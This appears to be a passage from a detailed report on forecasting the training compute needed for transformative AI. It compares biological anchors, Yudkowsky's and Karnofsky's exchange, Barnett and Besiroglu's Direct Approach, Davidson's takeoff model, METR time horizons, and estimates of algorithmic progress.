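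Cotra also listed ways to shorten the horizon. A human judge can reward a good step immediately, as adults praise children for doing homework whose benefits come years later. Developers might train a model on short steps of reasoning and have it chain them together. Skills learned on short tasks might also carry over to longer ones. The Dota program, for example, learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts around 20. Its fast tactics were good enough to make up for mediocre strategy.

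Several researchers had told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute, and she gave short horizons 20%. She gave medium horizons the most weight because she thought shortcuts could plausibly shorten a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude, but was less sure about five or six. The 15% for long horizons covers the case in which none of these shortcuts work.

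The compute requirement depends heavily on how well skills transfer. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fixed share of the training examples goes to one-second skills, the same share of the remainder to ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. The second case requires five orders of magnitude more compute, and in 2020 there was little evidence about which case was closer to the truth.

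### Genome and evolution

The genome anchor also assumes a long horizon, between 1 and 32 years, but far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and evolution found the brain by searching through genomes rather than adjusting each synapse separately. If AI researchers could search in a similarly compact way, they would need far fewer training examples.

Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Such a model would do millions of FLOP per parameter each second, compared with up to about a thousand for ordinary networks, and designing it might require knowing how genes build a brain. She found it more plausible to treat the genome as a measure of how much a model has to learn over long horizons, with everything else learned quickly. Her video-game problem also counts against that reading, because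 training a model with only as many parameters as a mouse's genome has bytes would have cost less than $3 million, and someone would probably have succeeded already. She gave this anchor a weight of 10%.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated the total computation done by animals over roughly 600 million years, or about 10^16 seconds. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. That makes 10^25 FLOP every second and 10^41 in total. She could have argued for a lower figure, because natural populations are much larger than an efficient search would need and survival is a noisy test of ability, but she kept 10^41, partly because she might have missed computation such as that needed to simulate the animals' DNA.

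### When every anchor is too low

Cotra put the last 10% of the weight on a compute requirement above the evolution anchor. The requirement could be that high if the usual training methods get stuck on poor solutions however large the network is, or if a transformative model has to be many orders of magnitude larger than a brain. In that case, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century, and she did not estimate how much compute it would need.

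Cotra kept this share to 10% because machine learning had already beaten evolution at some tasks. By her estimate, AlphaStar's training run used less computation than animal nervous systems together perform in one second. If AI training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. She thought 25% was defensible, but she didn't see how anyone could defend 50%.

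She assigns no matching weight to the case in which every anchor is too high. The low end of the lifetime distribution allows for somewhat less compute, but the method does not cover a design that would need much less than any of the anchors. Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism concerns this possibility.

### Would a different design need as much?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that the date of advanced AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have good graphs only for the first of these. He writes that "we know almost nothing" about how the requirement falls as knowledge grows. The brain's computation is the amount needed by one design that evolution happened to find, and engineers who understood intelligence better could build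 something that needs much less.

He gives reasons to expect large savings. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to spread its work over billions of slow parts. A chip can do billions of steps one after another, and some problems take far fewer operations that way. Synapses are also noisy, so the brain needs many of them to do a sum that a few transistors do exactly. By his figures, the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. (This last point is about energy, and it supports his claim about the number of operations only by analogy, as a sign that evolution doesn't produce perfect designs.)

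*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021) argues that the anchors bracket the compute that might be needed and don't have to identify how AI will work. Cotra's brute-force route sets only a soft upper bound, so a method that needs less compute would bring the date forward without contradicting her estimate. Cotra herself claims less in passages that Karnofsky quotes, where she treats her result as a rough central estimate. She considers it likely to be too early in the near term, when data or testing may hold developers back, and too late in the long term, when someone may find a different route.

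This reply succeeds only if the brute-force method would work. Yudkowsky suspected that it would not, and that a GPT-style network scaled up to Cotra's size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something close to such a network would probably be enough. Progress since then has so far favoured Karnofsky. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scaling trends had mostly held by early 2026, and the kind of paradigm change Yudkowsky expected had not happened. However, models have changed a good deal since GPT-3, and nobody has trained one anywhere near the size Cotra described.

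Even if the reply is right, it makes the anchors less useful for setting a date. Getting from the lowest median to the highest would take 13 years if compute grew 10x a year, and almost 22 years at 4x. Karnofsky also concedes that the anchors give someone who expects AI soon for other reasons no reason to expect it later. They are most useful against the view that advanced AI is too remote to think about, because much of the weight is on amounts of compute that developers could plausibly reach within decades.

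### Has training needed long horizons?

The evidence since 2020 favours short or medium horizons over long ones. In pretraining, a language model gets feedback on every word, which is a horizon of about a second or less. If skills learned this way transferred badly, models should have stayed poor at long tasks. But measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showed that models could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day, as Astral Codex Ten reported in February 2026. By May, METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was at least 16 hours. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model is expected to complete half the time.

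Current models' abilities come from reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model may work on a problem for a long time before it gets a score, which lengthens the effective horizon. Developers rarely publish how they divide compute between the two, so outsiders can't calculate the average horizon of a current model. Cotra also listed shortcuts that she thought were more likely to be ready in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Some have arrived early, since the reasoning models that appeared in 2024 already solved problems by chaining short steps together.

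Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training, while METR's is the length of task a finished model can complete. A model trained with a one-second horizon in Cotra's sense may be able to do a day's work. Astral Codex Ten confuses the two when it concludes that the short-horizon anchor is "ruled out" because models can do tasks of a few seconds and are not yet generally intelligent. Under that anchor, about 10^31 FLOP of short-horizon training would be enough with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have improved 3x a year since then, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about 100 times too little to test the anchor.

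The long-horizon anchor has become somewhat less persuasive. Astral Codex Ten points out that most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do, and that the average employee of an AI company may not stay for a year. But Cotra's argument was about how efficiently a model learns something new, and METR's time horizon doesn't measure that. A model could complete familiar programming tasks that take a person 16 hours and still need far more practice than a person to learn an unfamiliar profession.

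The choice of anchor may matter less than it seems. Astral Codex Ten finds that Cotra's forecast barely changes if one keeps only the medium-horizon anchor, because the higher and lower ones roughly cancel out. But if short horizons turn out to be enough, the median requirement falls from 3 × 10^34 to 10^31 FLOP. That brings the date forward by three and a half years if effective compute grows 10x a year, and by almost six if it grows 4x.

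## What do scaling laws and existing systems imply about the requirement?

Forecasters have two ways to estimate the compute requirement without starting from the brain, and each depends on at least one number that nobody has measured. They can extend a scaling curve down to the error at which a model's writing would pass for an expert's. Or they can start from the work AI can already do and estimate how much more compute it would need to do the rest.

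### How much text can pass for human?

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an early attempt, plotted the GPT-3 family's benchmark accuracy against loss and used Kaplan's scaling law to project the loss further. This method predicts test scores but doesn't establish which score would count as transformative. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a threshold that applies to any task a model can do in text. Their method, the Direct Approach, estimates how much a judge would have to read to tell the model's work from a human expert's. They argue that if a model could write whole scientific papers that experts couldn't tell from real ones, it would be at least as competent as the people who write them.

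The calculation starts with the scaling law that the Chinchilla team fitted:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or word fragments). E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because even a perfect model can't predict with certainty which of several reasonable words a person will choose. The other two terms add up to the excess loss, ε.

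Excess loss is also the average amount of evidence that each token gives about who wrote the text. A judge who starts at even odds and adds up this evidence will eventually become confident. The expected number of tokens is roughly

k ≈ s × (2γ − 1) × ln(γ / (1 − γ)) / ε

where γ is the confidence the judge wants and s is a slowdown factor. An ideal judge, who uses all the evidence, has s = 1. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human expert needs s times as much text as the ideal judge, perhaps because the expert notices only a fraction of the clues.

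### One case in numbers

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* puts the average scientific paper at about 5,600 tokens. Suppose the model has to pass for an expert over 10,000 tokens, the judge wants to be 90% sure, and the slowdown factor is 50. At 90% confidence, the two middle terms of the formula multiply to 1.76, so the excess loss has to fall to

ε = 50 × 1.76 / 10,000 = 0.0088

Epoch AI's central values for the scaling law are A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these, the cheapest way to reach 0.0088 is a model with about 2.4 × 10^14 parameters and 4.1 × 10^17 training tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which gives

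6 × (2.4 × 10^14) × (4.1 × 10^17) ≈ 6 × 10^32 FLOP

The model would have over 3,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla and would need far more text than people have ever published. Nobody could follow the recipe literally, so it serves only as a way to estimate the threshold.

The compute requirement is extremely sensitive to the inputs because loss falls so slowly. Doubling the length of text that has to pass multiplies the requirement by about 90. If the slowdown factor is 10 instead of 50, the requirement rises to 2 × 10^37 FLOP, and if it is 250, the requirement drops to 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch's staff had to guess this factor, and their 15th and 85th percentile guesses were about 10 and 290. Their guesses for the necessary length ran from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens, and that range alone changes the requirement by nearly eleven orders of magnitude.

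The scaling law is also uncertain. Epoch AI puts a standard deviation of 0.05 on both α and β. Raising both by that much, with everything else fixed, cuts the requirement in the worked case to 2 × 10^28 FLOP, while lowering both raises it to 10^39 FLOP. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, since a new fit to the same data would also change A and B. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* reports that when Epoch researchers tried to replicate the Chinchilla fit in 2024, they found inconsistencies in the data DeepMind had presented.

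In *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, Barnett suggests a rough way to narrow the range. Someone who thinks Chinchilla could write a coherent tweet but not a short blog post should choose a slowdown factor between 10 and 50. Similar reasoning led him to a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and 10^40 as a reasonable hard upper bound. Barnett and Besiroglu also proposed measuring the slowdown factor directly. Volunteers would uncover a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, and researchers would compare the volunteers with the ideal judge.

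### Why it is an upper bound

A model can be very good at a task without working the way a person does. A Go program may beat every human player while making moves that are immediately recognizable as a machine's. Copying an expert's habits and mistakes is extra work, so a model trained to solve problems could need less compute than one trained to pass for human. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat the difficulty of imitating an expert as an upper bound on the difficulty of doing the task well. The current use of reinforcement learning fits this argument because it rewards a model for solving a problem whether or not the solution looks human.

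The ceiling is valid only if the scaling law continues to hold and passing for an expert requires an expert's ability. Epoch AI thinks it is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as AI models of the present kind remain dominant. Its interactive model therefore keeps five-sevenths of the ceiling's distance above 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, so a ceiling of 10^35 becomes an estimate of about 10^32. The fraction is a judgement call, and in this example it brings the estimated date forward by about three years if effective compute grows 10x a year.

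### Does passing for an expert prove competence?

The most serious weakness is the reliance on a slow judge. In the worked case, an ideal judge would identify the model after 200 tokens, or about 150 words, but the human expert needs 10,000 tokens because she misses nearly all the clues. The model may still be a good scientist if the clues she misses are quirks of punctuation, but perhaps not if they are subtle errors in a proof. If the model had to fool the ideal judge for 10,000 tokens, the requirement would rise to about 7 × 10^43 FLOP. The lower figure, based on the human judge, is an upper bound on the compute needed for competent work only if the differences that experts overlook don't matter to that work.

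Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, found the approach elegant but disliked how it modeled the judge. He argued that a person who knew she was slow could correct for it, and that people also misread evidence as pointing to the wrong author. He also considered a model whose output is nearly perfect apart from rare, obvious mistakes, like an image generator that sometimes draws strange hands. The average amount of text needed to catch such a model would be a poor guide to any particular paper.

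Research also involves more than writing papers. Barnett grants this, but replies that a truly high-quality, non-fraudulent paper presumably comes from a process that carried out all the other steps. The judge would then have to detect fraud. A model without a laboratory could write a flawless account of an experiment that never took place, and the judge could not tell from the text alone.

Using loss on internet text to predict scientific ability has another problem. A reader of Barnett's post asked whether more training data with little relevance to science could keep lowering average loss without making a model better at science. Barnett acknowledges that the Chinchilla law may be a poor guide to learning scientific reasoning and that the method needs scaling data from better text.

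Errors can also build up over a long task. If a model gets each step of a 1,000-step task right 99.9% of the time, it completes the whole task without a mistake only 37% of the time. The Direct Approach partly allows for this, because a longer text requires a lower error per token. But training loss measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. A model with low loss can still make mistakes when it generates its own text, continue from them, and drift into passages unlike anything in its training data. A model that can detect and correct its mistakes will do better than this calculation suggests, so the size of the effect has to be measured.

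### Starting from the tasks AI can do

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures AI by the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, that it can "readily" perform. "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year.

In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's median requirement for AI that can do every cognitive task is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He puts the gap in effective compute between 20% of tasks and all of them at four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. He puts the gap between 1% and 20% at two orders of magnitude. Subtracting these gaps gives requirements of 10^32 FLOP for 20% of tasks and 10^30 FLOP for 1%.

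Some evidence for a small gap comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times as large, and people have at most twice as long to learn. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model three times larger also gets three times the data, so it takes nine times the compute. An increase in compute of less than one order of magnitude might therefore improve a model by more than the difference between a chimpanzee and a person. Davidson also considers the correlation between brain size and IQ.

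The case for a large gap is that AI's abilities are uneven. AI has an advantage where training data are plentiful, answers are easy to check, memory helps and mistakes do little harm. It could do 20% of the economy's tasks with these advantages and still be far from able to do the rest. Davidson notes that language models looked likely to solve some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training compute than others, and he expects this requirement to vary more across real jobs. This seems a better guide than the chimpanzee comparison, which leaves out the unevenness by treating intelligence as a single scale.

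The gap between 20% and full automation can't be larger than the gap between today's systems and full automation, so anyone who thinks full automation is close must also think the first gap is small. Davidson's simulations enforce this limit, which lowers their median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to about 3.3.

### The 2025 revision

Davidson took the requirement as given and worked backwards to partial automation. A 2025 update of his model reversed the calculation, starting from the leading systems of late 2024.

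The update puts their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Part of this estimate rests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model for which Meta has published the number of parameters and training tokens. For OpenAI's o1, the update had to guess the model's size from the price of using it. The next assumption is that these systems could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Of Davidson's six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100%, about 5.3 then remain:

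10^27 × 10^5.3 ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP

That is 5,000 times lower than 10^36. Most of the reduction comes from the starting point, since Davidson's figures implied that AI would need 10^30 FLOP to do even 1% of tasks. The exact starting share matters much less, since starting from 1% instead of 2.5% would raise the requirement only to 10^33 FLOP.

The evidence for 2.5% is thin. METR found that mid-2024 models could do software and research tasks at about the level of a fairly good researcher working for 30 minutes. On a later set of machine-learning problems, the best models matched what human researchers did in roughly four hours. As a sanity check, the update notes that 1% of a $500,000-a-year researcher's work is worth around $400 to $500 a month, which a company might well pay for AI tools. None of this measures a share of tasks, and the update treats anything from 1% to 10% as reasonable.

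There are two reasons to think the reduction should be smaller. First, Davidson stated his median in 2020 algorithms, but the update treats it as a 2022 figure. If algorithms improved 3x a year, 10^36 FLOP in 2020 was equivalent to about 10^35 in 2022, and the reduction is nearer 500-fold. Second, the update measures progress on AI research but applies a gap that Davidson estimated for the whole economy. He expected AI research to be easier to automate than most work, so 2.5% of research tasks could correspond to less than 1% of the economy's. Davidson had earlier used AI's market value to estimate the economy-wide share. That value was $10 billion to $100 billion a year, below the roughly $500 billion that 1% of the world's cognitive work would be worth.

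The size of the gap is still a guess. In the update's conservative scenario, the 2024 systems could do 1% of research tasks and the gap is eight orders of magnitude, which puts the requirement back at 10^35 FLOP.

### From effective compute to time horizons

More recent work replaces the share of tasks with a capability index or a time horizon, both of which researchers can measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

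score = σ(slope × (C − difficulty))

where C is the model's capability, each benchmark has its own slope and difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because the benchmarks overlap, the method can compare models that never took the same test.

They then related C to METR's time horizons. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, the result is

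time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Grok 4's capability of 2.51 corresponds to a horizon of about 108 minutes. The best models gained 0.55 capability points a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year.

This formula doesn't include compute, so estimating a compute requirement takes another assumption. Suppose that effective compute grew 10x a year over the same period, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, and that this growth produced the gains. Each 10x increase in effective compute then multiplies the horizon by 7.6. A working month is about 10,000 minutes, or 93 times Grok 4's horizon, so reaching it takes 2.2 more orders of magnitude of effective compute. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a horizon of one working month would require about 9 × 10^28 FLOP with 2025 algorithms. A horizon of one working year would require about 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP.

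METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which by the same conversion implies at least 12 times Grok 4's effective compute. There is no published training compute figure to check this estimate against.

The assumed growth rate of effective compute changes the estimated requirement but not the date. If effective compute actually grew 15x a year, a one-month horizon would need 2.6 more orders of magnitude instead of 2.2, but developers would also cover them faster and reach that horizon at the same time. While compute keeps growing at its past rate, this method gives the same date as extending the time-horizon trend. The compute figure affects the date only if that growth changes.

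### From a test score to a job

Predicting real work from benchmark results is the weakest step in these methods. The 85% fit of Ho and colleagues relates one set of tests to another, because METR's horizons also come from test tasks. Individual benchmarks fit the horizons less well. Among the 18 with enough data, the median fit explained 62% of the variation, and SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, predicted horizons worse than a simple average would have. A single capability number also does not show specialisation. Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified and fell short on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

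Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that researchers have found test questions from widely used benchmarks in training data. It recommends tracking performance on real tasks over time and keeping some test questions secret.

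The compute requirement depends heavily on how reliable the model must be. A model with a 50% horizon of one month fails half of its month-long tasks, which few employers would accept. If the chance of failure is constant for each hour of work, that model reaches 99% success only on tasks of up to about two and a half hours. To do month-long tasks with 99% success, it would need a 50% horizon of almost six years. By the conversion above, that raises the requirement from 9 × 10^28 to about 10^31 FLOP.

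A model that reliably does well on tests might still be unable to do an office job. Test tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the answer, while much office work depends on knowing the organisation and its people. But under Davidson's definition, which allows a year for changing how work is done, a model that would fail as a direct replacement for an employee might still automate many of her tasks. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says he knows of no straightforward way to measure AI's abilities across all cognitive tasks. Without such a measure, a forecaster can know a model's benchmark scores exactly and still be wrong by several orders of magnitude about the compute needed to automate the economy.

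### The estimates side by side

The estimates assume algorithms from different years, so the table restates each one in 2022 terms, assuming that algorithms improve 3x a year. The point estimates for transformative AI, full automation and the worked Direct Approach case range from 2 × 10^32 to 10^35 FLOP. Effective compute would take 2.7 years to grow from the lowest to the highest at 10x a year, or 4.5 years at 4x a year.

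This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the estimates depend on others. Davidson's simulations use Cotra's distribution for the requirement, and the 2025 update uses Davidson's gap, which rests partly on comparisons between brains. Only the Direct Approach and the time-horizon conversion are independent of biology.

| Estimate | Threshold | Algorithms | Requirement (FLOP) | In 2022 terms | Spread, in original terms |
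|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, medium-horizon anchor | Transformative AI | 2020 | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^33 | 10^28 to 10^41 across the six anchors' medians |
| Barnett and Besiroglu's method, worked case | 10,000 tokens that pass for an expert's | 2022 | 6 × 10^32 | 6 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^37 for slowdown factors from 250 to 10 |
| Barnett's own estimate | Transformative AI | 2022 | 10^30 to 10^35 | 10^30 to 10^35 | Hard upper bound of 10^40 |
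| Davidson | All cognitive tasks | 2020 | 10^36 | 10^35 | Simulations use Cotra's distribution |
| 2025 update of Davidson's model | Full automation | 2022 | 2 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^32 | 10^35 in the conservative scenario |
| Time-horizon conversion | Month-long tasks, 50% success | 2025 | 9 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^30 | 10^31 for 99% success |
| Time-horizon conversion | Year-long tasks, 50% success | 2025 | 1.4 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^31 | Not estimated |

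## How much do better algorithms and more computing at run time lower the requirement?

The compute requirement falls as algorithms improve. Davidson's requirement of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms falls to about 4 × 10^33 FLOP by 2025 if algorithms improve 3x a year, and to 10^31 FLOP if they improve 10x a year. Published estimates of the yearly rate range from under 2x to about 60x.

To measure progress in algorithms, researchers can pick a level of performance and compare the training compute it took to reach it in two different years. It is hard to find a level that makes sense for both. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) points out that no single benchmark can directly compare models of drastically different ability. Researchers have often used text prediction instead, but that misses gains from post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers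 teach a model to reason and carry out tasks.

### Holding a test score fixed

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made an early estimate of how much less compute was needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed had fallen 44-fold. That is a halving every 16 months, or an improvement of about 1.7x a year. A later estimate for image models, which Epoch AI uses in its interactive model, is 2.5x a year (80% interval 1.8x to 6x).

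Estimates of how much compute better algorithms save depend on which score a researcher holds fixed. An old method could have reached an easy score with slightly more compute, so newer methods seem to save little. But the old method might have needed an enormous amount to reach a hard score, in which case the researcher would attribute nearly all the improvement to better algorithms.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a single score. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted a version of the Chinchilla scaling law in which each parameter and each token counts for more as the years pass:

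N_eff = N × e^(a × t)

D_eff = D × e^(b × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference year, and N_eff and D_eff replace N and D in the law. Each year, a developer can shrink the model by a factor of e^a and the dataset by a factor of e^b without raising the loss. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed to reach a given loss falls by a factor of e^(a+b) a year. In the fitted model, it halved every eight to nine months, a rate that forecasters usually round to 3x a year.

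Even at that pace, better algorithms accounted for only 5–40% of the improvement in text prediction, according to the paper. Larger models and datasets accounted for the other 60–95%.

The 3x figure is much less certain than its popularity suggests. Developers adopted better methods and bought more compute during the same years, so the data can't cleanly separate the effects of the two. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 survey by Anson Ho, gives a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x from newer data. Ho also concedes that one of his papers wrongly assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of that paper's estimate.

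### Holding general capability fixed

Ho and colleagues replaced text prediction with the capability score C that they had built from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k, they needed models that differed in compute but shared the same training recipe. Three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, gave an average k of 0.168. They then worked out b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among those at the frontier. The yearly saving in compute is

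e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 points a year overall, so better software accounted for a little over half the gain and more training compute for the rest. The estimate excludes distilled models, which learn partly from another model's output, because their training compute understates what it took to make them.

The estimate of algorithmic progress depends on k, a measure of how much added compute improves performance, which was estimated from 12 models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives progress of 4x a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 family gives 20x. The estimate rises when compute seems to help less, because more of the observed progress is then attributed to algorithms. The paper reports suspicion of the Llama 3.1 result but no strong reason to drop it, and its full range is 1x to 50x.

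### Catching up is faster than moving ahead

The highest well-known estimate measures a different quantity, the rate at which the training compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and training compute figures from Epoch AI. For each of a series of scores, he found every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line through those models. The median slope was a 16x reduction in compute a year. An average weighted by his own judgement of how much each score should count was 57x.

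The slopes for individual scores ran from about 2x to 30,000x a year, a spread that casts doubt on the method. The steepest came from a score that Grok 3 reached first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with much less compute, by the available estimates. A week is too short for algorithms to improve by an order of magnitude. A critic suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both very large runs, had produced the whole result. When Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell only to 44x, and the critic withdrew the point.

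A single comparison also supports a high rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months after the older model's release, with a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute required would fall about 40x a year. But developers are more likely to have trained later models with popular benchmarks in mind, so some of the apparent reduction may not carry over to other work. Scher's overall estimate was 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. The critic forecast a fall of about 13x over the following year, which is not far from Scher's estimate.

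Catching up is easier than moving ahead because the follower has something to copy. DistilBERT, a language model distilled from Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of its training compute. Followers can also train on data generated by a stronger model, and they know that the goal is reachable. These advantages don't show the leading developer how to build a model better than any that exists.

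A date forecast therefore needs the frontier rate, the factor by which better methods each year cut the compute needed for an ability nobody has reached yet. This is harder to measure than the catch-up rate, because it depends on what would have happened if someone had trained a much larger model with older methods. Suppose a threshold is six orders of magnitude of effective compute away and training compute grows 5x a year. The wait is 5.1 years if algorithms improve 3x a year, and 4.1 years if they improve 6x a year. Using the 60x catch-up rate would give 2.4 years, but that rate applies only to matching systems that already exist.

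The catch-up rate is the right one for estimating how soon others can follow. If the first system to cross a threshold takes 10^28 FLOP to train, progress of 20x a year would cut the requirement to 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year later, about as much as Grok 4's training run used.

### Some gains appear only at scale

The frontier rate may not be fixed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained old and new kinds of language model instead of comparing published ones. They compared the LSTM, an older network that reads text one step at a time, with the Transformer, which has dominated the field since its introduction in 2017. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 FLOP of training, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

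For a training run of about 10^23 FLOP, the estimated total gain is about 3,360x over roughly a decade, or 2.23x a year. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of this on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 350. Balancing model size and data as Chinchilla did adds 3.7x, and all the other innovations counted add only 2.6x. For a developer who still trained with 10^16 FLOP, the decade's gain might have been just 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would have given through cheaper hardware.

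This means that algorithms can seem to improve when nobody has invented anything. Between the two measured points, the Transformer's advantage grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.42. If that held at larger scales, 5x annual growth in training compute would by itself double the measured efficiency gain every year. If compute grew only 2.5x a year, the efficiency gain would grow about 1.5x a year. Total growth in effective compute from these two sources would then drop from 10x a year to less than 4x. The date formula treats compute growth and algorithmic progress as separate factors, so it would understate the slowdown.

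The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The researchers had little compute, so their largest experiments used only 10^18 FLOP. Applying the results to a run of 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. They did not test post-training, and they took the effect of better data from earlier studies.

Better data may explain more of the progress than better architecture does. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and progress of 10x a year would make the later model about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that their designs differ enough to account for that. Developers have also moved from raw web pages to text that they filter heavily or generate for particular tasks, and they pay billions of dollars for it. Models kept improving during 2025, when training compute grew little. Better data would explain that, but algorithms whose gains depend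 on scale would not. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress, however, so Ho isn't convinced that better data is enough to explain it.

| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Data | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's image-recognition score | 15 rebuilt models | 1.7x | Not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Error in predicting text | Over 200 results, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
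| Ho and colleagues | Capability score, without distilled models | Frontier models, with 12 Llama models to measure the effect of compute | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Scher | Intelligence Index score, including distilled models | The models that reached each score with the least compute, 2023–2025 | 16x (median) to 57x (weighted average) | 2x to 200x, around an overall guess of 20x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Error in predicting text, for a run of about 10^23 FLOP | Their own experiments, up to 10^18 FLOP | 2.23x | Not given |
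| Ho's judgement for Epoch AI | Capability, with post-training included | All the published estimates | 10x | 2x to 50x |

Several other figures fall near the bottom of this range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of them: the halving time of about eight months, a guess of 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a 3x estimate from Gundlach's group. That last estimate concerns the cost of running models, not training them, so the agreement is partly a coincidence. For a forecast of the frontier, 3x now looks too low because it leaves out post-training. A figure between 3x and 10x fits the evidence better, though lower or higher values remain possible.

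### Finding better methods takes computation too

A bigger final run lets a developer get more out of methods it already has. Testing new methods also takes compute. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Other ideas work only at large scale. Reasoning training would probably have done little for a model as weak as GPT-2, so a laboratory limited to models of that size could have had the right idea and rejected it. Most R&D compute at the companies Denain and Wu studied went to something other than final runs, as one would expect if testing ideas takes a lot of compute.

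A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that if computation had never become cheaper, most of the clever algorithms would not exist. We can't test this with past data, because computation became cheaper over the same period that algorithms improved. Improving training data may also depend less on large experiments than improving architectures does. Still, a forecaster who expects growth in compute to slow should probably expect algorithmic progress to slow as well.

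### Paying when the model runs

Since 2024, developers have also been able to lower the training requirement by letting the model work longer on each question. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers teaches a reasoning model to try several approaches, detect errors and keep going. The model can then make good use of thousands of extra tokens, whereas an older model would soon start to ramble or repeat itself.

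Epoch AI's researchers estimate that an ordinary model would have needed roughly ten times the training compute to match early reasoning models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on some benchmarks, this gain in training efficiency was as large as the one from the Transformer.

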